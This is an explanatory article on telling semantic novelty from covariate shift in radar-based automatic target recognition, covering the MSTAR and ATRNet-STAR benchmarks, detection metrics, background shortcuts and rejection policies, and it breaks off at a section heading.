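# Semantic novelty and covariate shift in target recognition

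## Two ways an input can be unfamiliar

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns an object in a sensor image to one of a fixed list of target classes. Suppose a model has learned ten types of military vehicle from radar images, all taken by an aircraft looking down at 17° below the horizontal. If the aircraft then images a T-72 tank, one of the ten types, at a much steeper 45°, the image is a case of covariate shift, which means a known class appears under conditions that differ from those in training. If it images a HMMWV, a light utility truck outside the ten types, at the usual 17°, the image is a case of semantic novelty, which means the object's class was not in the training data. The literature also calls this semantic shift. Both images differ from the training data, but only the tank has a correct label on the model's list.

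### From radar image to class label

ATR can work on images from infrared and video cameras or laser radar, but much of the published work on vehicles uses synthetic-aperture radar (SAR). A SAR sensor sends out microwave pulses as its aircraft or satellite moves. Processing combines the echoes received along the path as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives much finer detail than the real antenna could. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes each pixel as encoding the energy and timing of radar echoes. The radar supplies its own illumination, so it works at night, and it also works in nearly all weather.

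A vehicle in a SAR image looks little like a vehicle in a photograph. Most of the signal comes from a few bright points where corners and flat plates reflect the pulse straight back. In the images of an M35 truck in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997), a bright return comes from the corner where two walls of the truck bed meet its floor. If the truck turns a little, or the depression angle (the beam's angle below the horizontal) changes, other surfaces may line up with the beam. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that even relatively small changes in either angle may alter the dominant bright points. Images of one vehicle type then vary more, and different types become harder to tell apart.

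A full SAR scene may cover a square kilometre or more. According to Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a prescreener typically runs over the whole scene and selects "chips", small images of perhaps a few hundred square metres each, around anything that might be a target. The system that Novak and colleagues built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory shows what can happen next:

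1. A detector finds objects with high radar contrast and cuts out a chip around each.
2. A discrimination stage measures features such as the object's length and width, and drops the objects that look least like targets.
3. A classifier compares each remaining chip with stored templates, 72 for each vehicle type, which between them cover the full circle of headings.
4. Human analysts review the best match and its confidence value.

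Most recent systems use a neural network instead of templates, but they still take a chip as input and output a class label.

Unlisted vehicles reach the classifier by design. *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, 1993) describes the preceding stage as ideally removing natural clutter, such as trees, and passing on every man-made object. That includes unlisted vehicles such as the HMMWV.

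The classifier then has no way to reject the input. A typical network computes one number per class, and a function called softmax turns the ten numbers into ten positive shares that sum to 1. The label is the class with the largest share. The shares sum to 1 whether the input is a T-72, a HMMWV or a garden shed, so the network always chooses a known class. Even a large share is weak evidence that the label is right. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that such classifiers can put objects of unknown classes into a known category with high confidence. Template matching has the same defect, since some template is always the nearest, unless the designers add "unknown" as a permitted answer, as Novak's group did.

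### The two shifts defined

Let x be an image and y the true class of the object in it. Training data come from a joint distribution of x and y, and a shift is a difference between that distribution and the one in deployment.

In semantic novelty the classes of the test inputs are disjoint from the classes in the training data:

$$Y_{\text{test}} \cap Y_{\text{train}} = \varnothing$$

Real traffic mixes known and new vehicles, so the condition describes the novel part of the stream and not the whole of it.

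In covariate shift the distribution of images changes while the relation between image and label stays the same:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. A T-72 at 45° produces patterns of bright points that are rare or absent in the training set, but the correct label is still T-72. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The causes they list include blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and use of a system outside the domain it was built for. Classes are missing from training data for different reasons, since examples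 of them may be too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect.

The distribution of images changes in both cases. As Yang and colleagues point out, a change in the classes also changes the images. An unusual-looking image is therefore evidence of a shift, but it isn't enough to tell which kind.

Papers use different formulas for the semantic side. Hodge and colleagues illustrate "label shift" with the arrival of a new class, and define it as a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. Read literally, that describes giving new labels to the same images, not the appearance of a new class such as a HMMWV. The paper's benchmark for semantic shift nevertheless follows the disjoint-class definition in practice, because it draws its unseen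 images from classes that are not in the training set.

More useful than their formula is their picture of the two shifts as separate axes. An input can move along either axis, along both or along neither, which gives four cases:

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | A T-72 on open grass, near the training angle. No shift. | A T-72 at 45°, or with fuel drums on its rear. Covariate shift. |
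| **New class** | A HMMWV on the same grass, near the training angle. Semantic novelty. | A HMMWV at 45°, half hidden by a tree line. Both shifts. |

New vehicles in the field probably fall most often in the lower right cell, where both the class and the conditions are unfamiliar, because nobody controls the conditions to match those in training.

The same vehicle can belong to different rows, depending on the training list. The D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck are two of the ten known classes in the most common radar benchmark, but Wise and colleagues use them as "confusers", objects that a system should not mistake for a target.

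### The MSTAR vehicle images

That benchmark is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. An airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories imaged vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips in the public release. The chips show 11 target types at a resolution of about 30 cm and at depression angles of 15°, 17°, 30° and 45°.

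*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the 3,671 images at 17° form the training set and the 3,203 images at 15° form the test set. The radar angle therefore differs by two degrees between training and testing. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) includes a table of commonly used targets, in which the same individual vehicles, identified by serial number, appear at both angles. Only three of the ten types in that table have images at 30° and 45°.

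Operating conditions are the state of the target, the environment and the sensor when the radar takes the image. Standard operating conditions are test conditions close to those of training, such as the two-degree move. For extended operating conditions, researchers deliberately move the test further from training. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explain in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that the programme designed its extended set to reflect real battlefields, with changes such as turned turrets, partial concealment and variation within a vehicle type. As Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf define them, the extended tests keep the same ten classes, so they measure tolerance of covariate shift, and a good score is no evidence of how a system handles new classes. The same survey found more than 17 versions of the standard test in the literature and more than 33 of the extended one, so figures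 from two papers may not be comparable even when both are labelled "MSTAR, extended conditions".

MSTAR is small and old by current standards. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that it has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, while the collection they built to replace it has 194,324 images of 40 types. They also report that accuracy on MSTAR has reached nearly 99%, which makes it hard to distinguish good methods from better ones. Most of the public images come from one location and show the vehicle centred on grass. Classifiers can score well on MSTAR even when the target is absent from the scene, because the background alone is enough to identify the class. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list this among the data set's main flaws. A measure of familiarity tuned on these images may therefore be responding to the background instead of the vehicle.

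More than half of SAR ATR studies still use MSTAR, by Liu and colleagues' count. Flying a radar over military vehicles is expensive, the results are often sensitive, and labelling them takes expertise. MSTAR is public, comes as ready-cut chips with detailed records of angle and vehicle, and has three decades of results to compare against. But methods that performed well on earlier data sets did not cope with the changes of viewing angle and scene in the newer collection, which suggests that testing on MSTAR misses this weakness.

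### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier that assigns a label to every input needs a separate check for unfamiliar ones. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score s(x) for how familiar an input x is and flags the input if s(x) falls below a threshold t. The system can then reject the input by withholding the label.

Such a detector can flag an input that the system should have accepted, or accept one that it should have flagged. Raising the threshold makes the first error more common and the second less common. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores of the two groups of inputs do not overlap.

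Papers differ on which group counts as positive. Yang and colleagues treat known, acceptable inputs as positive and inputs that should be flagged as negative. The true positive rate is then the share of acceptable inputs that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of inputs that should be flagged but pass. A "false positive" here is, for example, a HMMWV that passes with a tank's label. Many readers will expect the opposite, because in everyday use the alarm is the positive result. The radar term "false alarm" can add to the confusion, because it means a non-target that the system takes for a target.

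Two summary figures recur throughout the literature:

- **AUROC** is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen input that should be flagged. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.
- **The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate** fixes the threshold so that 95% of acceptable inputs pass, then gives the share of the other group that passes with them. Lower is better.

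If an author swaps the positive and negative groups and reverses the score to match, AUROC stays the same, but the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) usually changes. After the swap, FPR95 measures a different quantity, the share of acceptable inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the rest. AUROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a deployed system uses one, so two detectors with equal AUROC can perform quite differently at the threshold a user needs.

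Neither figure can be interpreted until someone has decided which inputs are acceptable. The T-72 at 45° could go in either group, and moving it from one to the other changes the AUROC even though the detector stays the same.

Novak and colleagues counted errors of both kinds in one early test on MSTAR vehicles. They built templates from ten vehicles and tested on eight others, of which six were further examples of known types and two were confusers, the HMMWV and the M35 truck. With images at 0.3 m resolution, the classifier declared 55 of 1,527 images of known types "unknown" and gave 61 of 499 confuser images a known label, for a true positive rate of 96.4% and a false positive rate of 12.2%. With templates and test images both at 1 m resolution, the true positive rate fell only slightly, to 94.5%, but the false positive rate rose to 60.5%. At that resolution the classifier labelled 145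 of the 244 HMMWV images as an M113 armoured personnel carrier.

Most of the 0.3 m errors came from two vehicles. Of the 55 needless "unknowns", 39 were images of a T-72 with fuel drums on its rear, which the T-72 in the templates did not have. Another T-72, without side skirts, accounted for only 4. Of the 61 wrongly labelled confuser images, 57 showed the HMMWV. Tightening the rule for "unknown" would have rejected more of the HMMWV images, but also more images of a tank the classifier was meant to recognise.

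## Sorting changes into the two kinds and testing them separately

Novak's group counted 39 "unknown" verdicts on a T-72 with fuel drums as errors, because their class list had a single entry for the T-72, with or without drums. If the list had contained one entry for each version, with templates for only one of them, the same verdicts on the same images would have been correct. Sorting therefore starts from the class list:

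1. Write down the classes and, next to each one, the decision that its label serves.
2. List the operating conditions the system is likely to meet, taking target, environment and sensor in turn.
3. For each expected change, ask whether the object still has a correct label on the list, and whether the training data cover the conditions. The two answers pick out a cell of the two-by-two table.

### How fine the class list is

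*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier trained on photographs of two classes, dogs and vehicles, and then given a photograph of a cat. The training data contained no cats, so this is semantic novelty under the disjoint-class definition. But the network didn't have to learn what separates dogs from other animals. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles instead, in which case the cat is an unusual-looking member of a known class. The paper calls this "semantically-grounded covariate shift". Accuracy on dogs and vehicles can't show which distinction the network learned, since both predict the same labels.

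The researchers kept such cases out of the paper's test set of photographs. For every pair of training classes, they looked up a common ancestor in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They then moved up from each class to the category just below such an ancestor, which is the broadest category the classifier could have learned while still telling its classes apart. They avoided test classes that fell inside these broader categories.

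The designer of an ATR system can't leave out ambiguous cases, because they will turn up in the field. Liu and colleagues sorted the civilian vehicles of ATRNet-STAR into 4 classes, 21 subclasses and 40 types. Two of the types, the EV160B and the QQ3, are mini cars from different makers. If a model trained on the QQ3 but not the EV160B is shown an EV160B, the kind of change depends on the labels the model uses. The change is covariate shift if the model only has to output "car", because that label is still correct. If the model has to output the vehicle type, the change is semantic novelty, because the model has no label for the EV160B.

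The decision in step 1 determines how fine the list should be. Two vehicles need separate entries only if the user would act differently on them. The sensor also limits how fine the list can be, because no score computed from an image can separate two classes if the image doesn't contain the difference between them. ImageNet-OOD also excludes pairs such as violin and viola, which people can hardly tell apart in a photograph unless they can compare the sizes side by side. Radar has the same problem at coarse resolution. Novak's classifier, for example, classified most of its HMMWV images at 1 m resolution as M113s.

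### The extended conditions one by one

Keydel and colleagues' catalogue for MSTAR is a good start for step 2, at least for radar. It covers all headings, a range of depression angles, squint angle, articulation, configuration, obscuration and variation within a class. If the class list has entries such as "T-72", all of these are covariate shift. They change the radar image in different ways, partly through layover, in which the top of an object appears displaced towards the radar because it is nearer than the base and its echoes arrive earlier.

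| Condition | Effect on the radar image |
|---|---|
| Depression angle | A steeper view shortens the shadow and increases the layover. Other surfaces may give the brightest returns. |
| Squint angle (how far the beam points ahead of or behind a right angle to the flight path) | The shadow follows the line of sight, while layover stays at right angles to a level flight path, so the two no longer line up. |
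| Articulation, such as a turned turret | Returns from the turret and gun move, appear or vanish. Most of those from the hull stay. |
| Configuration, such as fuel drums or searchlights | The added parts bring new returns and may block old ones. |
| Obscuration | An object between radar and vehicle puts part of the vehicle in shadow. A tall object behind the vehicle can lay its own returns over it. |
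| Variation within a class | Differences in production, repair and wear change the position and strength of individual returns. |

Simple geometry gives the size of the first effect. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h seen at depression angle θ casts a shadow of length h/tan θ, and layover moves its top towards the radar by h tan θ. For a vehicle 2 m high, the shadow shrinks from 6.5 m at 17° to 3.5 m at 30° and 2 m at 45°, while the layover grows from 0.6 m to 1.2 m and 2 m. At a resolution of 30 cm, going from 17° to 45° shifts the top by between four and five resolution cells.

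Bhanu and Jones (1999), in *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, used the positions and strengths of the bright points in the image to recognise vehicles. When the turret of a T-72 or a ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun turned, these features largely persisted, with positions within about one pixel and strengths within about ten percent. They also persisted across configuration variants and a small change in depression angle. In a later paper, *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models*, Bhanu and Jones add that their system had more difficulty with configuration differences than with articulation. The comparison isn't quite even, because the articulation tests used the same physical vehicle, while the configuration tests used different ones.

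For a long time, obscuration was the least realistic part of such tests. Bhanu and Jones had no public radar images of partly hidden vehicles, so they simulated them by deleting bright points one by one from one side of the target. Other researchers set part of the image to zero. Liu and colleagues collected real cases, including one SUV at the same viewing angles on bare soil, at a factory and in woodland. At the factory, the radar shadows of buildings and roadside trees can darken the vehicle. In the woodland, layover from nearby trees adds returns that don't come from the vehicle. Setting pixels to zero imitates the lost returns but not the added ones, so a system that works on zeroed images may still fail when the vehicle is near trees.

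Infrared and visible cameras each need their own list of changes. An infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so its list starts with what affects their temperature: whether the engine has been running, how long the sun has shone on the vehicle, and the time of day. Around sunrise and sunset, a parked vehicle can pass through the same temperature as the ground and almost disappear. Rain evens out temperatures and fog weakens contrast. Terrain also matters because dry sand and wet grass warm and cool at different rates. The sensor settings include gain, focus and polarity, which determines whether hot surfaces appear white or black. Switching polarity inverts every pixel without changing the target. The list for a visible camera would include the direction and strength of the light, haze, dust, snow, exposure, zoom and image compression. Radar also has sensor settings, such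 as frequency band and polarisation (the orientation of the transmitted and received waves). None of these changes turns a listed vehicle into an unlisted one, so they are all covariate shift.

### Cases that could go in either row

A new variant of a known tank counts as a known class if the class list has one entry for the whole tank family. If the list has separate entries for the older variants because the user treats them differently, the new variant is a new class.

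Added armour follows the same rule, although it may change the image much more. Blocks of reactive armour cover smooth plates with many small edges and corners, and a T-72 fitted with them might differ more from a bare T-72 than one tank type differs from another. It is still a T-72, but if the label is used to choose a weapon, the armour matters to that decision and "T-72 with added armour" should have its own label. It is then a new class until the training data include examples of it.

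A decoy can be a new kind of object and still produce a familiar image. An inflatable T-72 with radar reflectors inside counts as semantic novelty, however good the imitation, because a list of real vehicles has no correct label for it. The better the decoy, the less well a familiarity score separates it from the tank, and if the two score the same, changing the threshold won't help. A second sensor might distinguish them if it measures something the builder did not copy, such as engine heat. Designers who have images of likely decoys can also add "decoy" to the class list, which turns the problem into ordinary classification.

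A civilian truck carrying a weapon can reveal a fault in the class list. If the classes are chassis types, the truck is a configuration variant and its chassis label is correct, but a user who needs to know whether the vehicle is armed can't tell from that label. An out-of-distribution detector can't fix this. The designers need separate classes for armed and unarmed trucks, and the armed truck is then a new class until the model has trained on examples. If the user decides only after deployment that armed trucks should count as targets, the correct label for the same image changes. This change is neither covariate shift nor semantic novelty, and the model needs new labels and retraining.

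### A four-cell test from MSTAR

The usual extended tests keep the class list fixed, so they fill only the top row of the table. The public MSTAR images can fill all four cells. One version trains a model on 17° images of the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the BRDM-2 wheeled scout car and the ZSU-23/4. It holds out the T-72 as the new class, then tests all four vehicles at 15° and 30°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the chip counts and serial numbers used below in its tables. The training set has 299 + 298 + 299 = 896 chips.

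| | Familiar angle, 15° | Changed angle, 30° |
|---|---|---|
| **Known: 2S1 (B01), BRDM-2 (E-71), ZSU-23/4 (D08)** | 274 + 274 + 274 = 822 chips | 288 + 287 + 288 = 863 chips |
| **New: T-72** | 196 chips, serial 132 | 288 chips, serial A64 |

The known row contains the same three physical vehicles at 15°, 17° and 30°. In the new row, the T-72 is tank 132 at 15° and tank A64 at 30°. If it scores as less familiar at 30°, the cause could be the steeper view or some difference between the two tanks. The tables of Fu and colleagues list A64 at 17° and 30° but not at 15°.

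No T-72 is in the training set, so the T-72 chips at 17° are available for testing, including 299 of A64. Using A64 at both 17° and 30° keeps the tank constant, although 17° is two degrees off the 15° used for the known vehicles. The tester can also measure the effect of the serial number by scoring several T-72s at 17°, where the tables list 232 chips of serial 132 and 299 each of A04, A05 and A07. The angle is the same for all of them, so any spread in their scores comes from the individual tank or its surroundings.

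The chip counts are another reason to be wary of serial 132. It has 232 chips at 17° and 196 at 15°, almost the same as the BMP-2 and BTR-70 personnel carriers. A04, A05 and A07 each have 299 and 274, the same as the 2S1 and the ZSU-23/4. This suggests the radar imaged serial 132 on a different occasion from the three training vehicles, perhaps on different ground. If so, the A-series tanks are the safer choice for the 15° cell.

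The four cells form six pairs, and each pair supports a different comparison:

| Pair | What differs | What the AUROC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known at 15°, T-72 at 15° | Class | Response to semantic novelty |
| Known at 15°, known at 30° | Angle | Response to covariate shift |
| Known at 30°, T-72 at 30° | Class | Response to semantic novelty once the angle has changed |
| T-72 at 15°, T-72 at 30° | Angle, if the tank is the same | Response to the angle for a class outside the training data |
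| Known at 15°, T-72 at 30° | Class and angle | Response to both changes together, with no way to separate them |
| Known at 30°, T-72 at 15° | Class and angle | Which change lowers the familiarity score more |

The last pair is the hardest for a system that should accept known vehicles at 30° and reject every T-72. If the AUROC is below 50% with known vehicles as the acceptable group, a T-72 at 15° usually scores as more familiar than a known vehicle at 30°, and a threshold strict enough to catch most T-72s will probably reject even more known vehicles. A paper that reports only known vehicles at 15° against T-72s at 30° could show an excellent AUROC for a detector with this defect.

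Bhanu and Jones ran a test of this kind in 2001, but changed configuration instead of angle. Their system held models of one BMP-2, one T-72, one BTR-70 and one ZSU-23/4. They tested it on other BMP-2s and T-72s and on the BRDM-2, the new class, all at 15°. At one setting, the system labeled about 20% of the images of known types and about 72% of the BRDM-2 images "unknown". The published table has no row for the exact vehicles used for the models, so one can't tell how much of the 20% the system would have rejected without the change in configuration.

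The choice of held-out vehicle also affects the result. Bhanu and Jones counted how often pairs of bright points on one vehicle matched pairs on the other three. For the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70, 90% of the pairs had up to about 270 matches each. For the ZSU-23/4, 90% had up to 78, because its bright points spread over a larger area. A ZSU-23/4 is therefore probably easier to recognise as new than a T-72. The other vehicles in the training set matter too. The BRDM-2 is the only wheeled vehicle in the proposed set, so a network could identify it by features that all wheeled carriers share. It might then mistake a held-out BTR-60 for a BRDM-2, as in the dog-and-vehicle example. Repeating the test with each vehicle held out in turn, and reporting the results separately, would show how much the choice matters.

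The 863 chips of known vehicles at 30° show only three physical vehicles, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, also warns that images of one vehicle at neighbouring headings are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them on both sides. If the tester needs extra chips at 17° to set a threshold, they should assign whole ranges of headings to one side of the split or the other.

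### When the ground gives the class away

Each comparison in the table assumes that only what the middle column lists differs. In MSTAR, the clutter (radar returns from the ground around the vehicles) often differs too. If each vehicle type stood on its own patch of grass and the aircraft imaged the same patch at 17° and 15°, the clutter would predict the class in both the training set and the test set. This correlation isn't causal, because the ground doesn't determine the vehicle's type, and it would disappear if the vehicles moved elsewhere.

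Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much classifiers rely on it. They divided each MSTAR chip into target, shadow and clutter and computed the Shapley value of each region, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. For region i in the set N of three regions,

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

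Here v(S) is the network's score for the true class when the regions in S keep their original pixels and noise fills the rest. The Shapley value of region i is the average gain in this score from restoring that region, over every order of restoring the three regions.

Across eight networks, background clutter such as grass accounted for between 27% and 50% of the result. The network that relied most on clutter, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, also had the highest accuracy on the standard test, at 98.2%. Clutter's share in that network was 49.7%, compared with 27.4% for the vehicle itself.

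One cause was the ratio of average target brightness to average clutter brightness, which varied from class to class in nearly the same pattern in the training and test sets. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter to give every image a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, the clutter share fell. Networks with many parameters still relied on clutter, probably through its texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

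Shaya tested this more directly by training networks on images with the vehicle removed. On MSTAR, he set the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 chip to zero, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A ConvNeXt-Small trained and tested on these frames identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This is a single-author preprint, but the effect held over three training runs and agrees with two decades of earlier work on MSTAR. The experiment shows only that the clutter contains class information. A network given the whole chip could in principle not use that information, but the Shapley values are evidence that networks do use it.

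In the four-cell test, background clutter can be mistaken for semantic novelty. Suppose the T-72 stood on rougher grass than the three training vehicles. A detector that responds to the grass will flag the T-72 at 15° and get a high AUROC for semantic novelty, but it would also flag a 2S1 on the same spot and might not flag a T-72 parked where the 2S1 had been. Conversely, if the T-72 stood on the same patch as a training vehicle, the familiar background could mask the detector's response to the unfamiliar tank.

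Shaya recommends reporting accuracy with two controls, one with only the background and one with only the target, and the same controls work for detectors. The tester trains and scores the whole system three times, on full chips, on the background with the vehicle masked, and on the vehicle with the background masked. If the background-only system separates the T-72 from the known vehicles with an AUROC well above 50%, the full-chip figure isn't clean evidence that the system responds to the vehicle. The tester should use the same mask in training and testing, because a network that has never received a black square may react to the square itself. The mask should also be the same size for every chip, or its outline will reveal the size of the vehicle.

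Networks can still rely on the background in newer data with more varied scenes. On the standard split of ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's network reached 63.3% with the vehicle removed, where chance is 2.5%. When he trained the network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on the factory, city and woodland scenes, including the background reduced accuracy from 30.8% on the vehicle alone to 22.8% on full chips. Pretraining on radar images didn't remove the problem either. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ConvNeXt on background alone, on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

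The standard split probably explains part of the 63.3%. The sandstone scene has 15,360 ground-range images, which is exactly 40 vehicle types × 12 headings × 4 depression angles × 2 bands × 4 polarisations. The split randomly assigns 70% of images to training and 30% to testing, so many test images must have a counterpart in training that differs only in polarisation. The ground in the two images would be the same. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts each one twice, in two coordinate systems, and that the public release has 97,375 distinct ground-range chips.

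Viewing angle, like ground, can become a cue to the class. In another of Shaya's experiments on ATRNet-STAR, networks trained on all 40 types at 15° and on 30 of them at 60° as well. Their accuracy at 60° on the other ten types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had 60° training images. They labelled 89.5% of these images as one of the 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the networks learning to treat the look of a 60° image as a sign of those 30 types. In a four-cell test, every training class should therefore have the same angles, scenes and sensor settings.

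ATRNet-STAR can meet that requirement if the tester chooses the images carefully. Liu and colleagues provide five extended tests, which change the scene, depression angle, heading, band or polarisation. All five keep the 40 types, so the tester still has to hold some out. The hierarchy of types lets the tester vary how new the held-out types are, from one mini car, with another left in training, to the whole class of special-purpose vehicles. The official scene test suits this poorly, because only 11 types appear on bare soil and in woodland, and the city images cover one radar band and a denser set of headings than the rest. The factory and sandstone scenes have all 40 types, both bands and the same spacing of headings. Liu and colleagues imaged the factory several times and moved the vehicles in between. If the image records identify those rounds, the tester could train on one round, use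 another for the two cells with a familiar scene, and use sandstone for the two with a changed scene.

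## Deciding whether changed conditions should cause rejection

The four-cell test leaves open which images the system should accept. Nobody disputes that it should reject a T-72 when the class list has no T-72. The dispute is about known vehicles at a new angle, in rain or on unfamiliar ground. In their survey of out-of-distribution detection, Yang and colleagues note that most researchers try to flag only new classes, while some would flag covariate shift too, because it usually causes a significant drop in accuracy. There are three policies to choose from:

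- Under the generalisation policy, the system accepts every known class in any conditions, and the designers have to make the model label it correctly.
- Under the failure-detection policy, the system rejects the images that its model would mislabel and accepts the rest.
- Under the envelope policy, the system rejects every image from outside the validated envelope, which is the set of operating conditions in which someone has tested the model and found it acceptable. Some of the rejected images are ones the model would have labelled correctly.

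### How much accuracy is at stake

On MSTAR, accuracy falls only slightly after a moderate change in depression angle but sharply after a large one. The methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed in 2020 were trained at 17° on the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23/4. They averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. Guessing among the three vehicles would give about 33%. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports an accuracy above 94% at 30° with the T-72 as a fourth class. As in the four-cell test, the T-72 at 30° is probably a different tank from the one used in training, so the change in angle may not explain all of the errors.

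Suppose a classifier has the survey's average accuracy. MSTAR has 863 chips of the three vehicles at 30° and 878 at 45°. How many of them a detector should pass depends entirely on the policy:

| Policy | Acceptable at 30° | Acceptable at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 863 | 878 |
| Failure detection | 847 | 670 |
| Envelope that ends at 17° | 0 | 0 |

A detector that flags every 45° image makes 878 errors under the generalisation policy and none under the envelope policy. Under failure detection, it blocks 208 wrong labels but also 670 correct ones.

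Accuracy falls more on newer, more varied data. When Shaya trained a network only on ATRNet-STAR images at 15°, it scored 88.0% on held-out images at that angle, 54.6% at 30°, 41.0% at 45° and 22.4% at 60°. Across all the combinations of training angles he tried, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. The task is harder than the MSTAR one because it has 40 types to tell apart instead of three. Shaya also used only 230 training images per type, spread over several scenes, two radar bands and four polarisations.

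The difference in degrees between training and test angles is only a rough guide to how much accuracy falls. A network trained at 45° scored 71.9% at 30° but 41.6% at 60°, although both are 15° away. Changing the scene lowered accuracy more than most changes of angle did. The network that scored 22.8% on new scenes had scored 96.8% on held-out images from its training scenes.

For infrared, the closest equivalent is a test on the DSIAC collection, US Army videos of vehicles driving in circles in a desert, filmed from 1 to 5 km away. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a modified version of the YOLOv5 object detector on four vehicles at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 km. Its mean average precision was 99.6% at those ranges and 37.7% at 3.0 km. The unmodified YOLOv5 fell from 99.4% to 26% or 27% (the paper gives both figures). Average precision at 3.0 km varied widely between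 vehicles; it was 62.2% for the T-72 and 16.3% for a pickup truck.

Mean average precision measures detection as well as classification. The system has to find each vehicle in the full frame, draw a box that sufficiently overlaps the true one, and name the vehicle. Some of the loss therefore comes from vehicles the system missed altogether, which rejection can't address because the system gave them no label to reject.

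The drop of 62 points also overstates the effect of the extra 500 m. A vehicle at 3.0 km looks only 17% smaller in width and height than at 2.5 km. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the smaller, less detailed targets and the different clutter caused the drop. Another likely cause is how they split the data. The collection has one daytime and one night-time video of each vehicle at each range, so the training and test frames at the shorter ranges must come from the same one-minute videos. Many test frames are probably near-copies of training frames, which would make 99.6% too high as an estimate for a new video at 2 km.

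### Why the formal definition doesn't settle the matter

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same. It is tempting to conclude that a model which has learned p(y|x) should be right in the new conditions too. But p(y|x) is a fact about vehicles and images, and the network has only an estimate of it, q(y|x). Training adjusts q to reduce the average loss over the training distribution:

$$\int p_{\text{train}}(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\bigl[-\log q(y\mid x)\bigr]\,dx$$

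The integrand is zero wherever p_train(x) is zero, whatever q is. Two networks could therefore agree on every image at 17°, reach the same training loss and disagree on every image at 45°. A network's output at 45° depends on its architecture, starting weights and any artificial variations the designers added to the training images. So accuracy can fall to 22% even when the definition of covariate shift holds exactly.

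Fog and low resolution cause a different problem, because they can remove the information that identifies the class. The lowest error probability that any classifier can achieve on an image x is

$$1-\max_y p(y\mid x)$$

For a sharp image of a T-72, the lowest achievable error rate may be close to zero. In thick fog, a T-72, a BMP-2 and a truck might all produce the same grey patch. If the three are equally likely, every classifier will be wrong two times in three on average. The vehicle's correct label is still on the list, but nobody can reliably determine it from the image.

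The remedies differ too. If the network fails because it had no training data at 45°, the designers can collect some and retrain the network so that it can accept such images. If the fog has removed the information, more training won't help, and the user needs another sensor or a closer look.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that covariate shifts range from harmless to task-invalidating, and that a system should reject some of them even when the label happens to be right. They studied medical and industrial images, but ATR has a similar range. A slight change in an infrared camera's gain is nearly harmless, a steep radar angle is more serious, and fog that hides the vehicle invalidates the task. If Anthony, Liang and colleagues are right, deciding whether to reject an input requires knowing which covariate shift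 occurred and how large it is.

### The case for generalising

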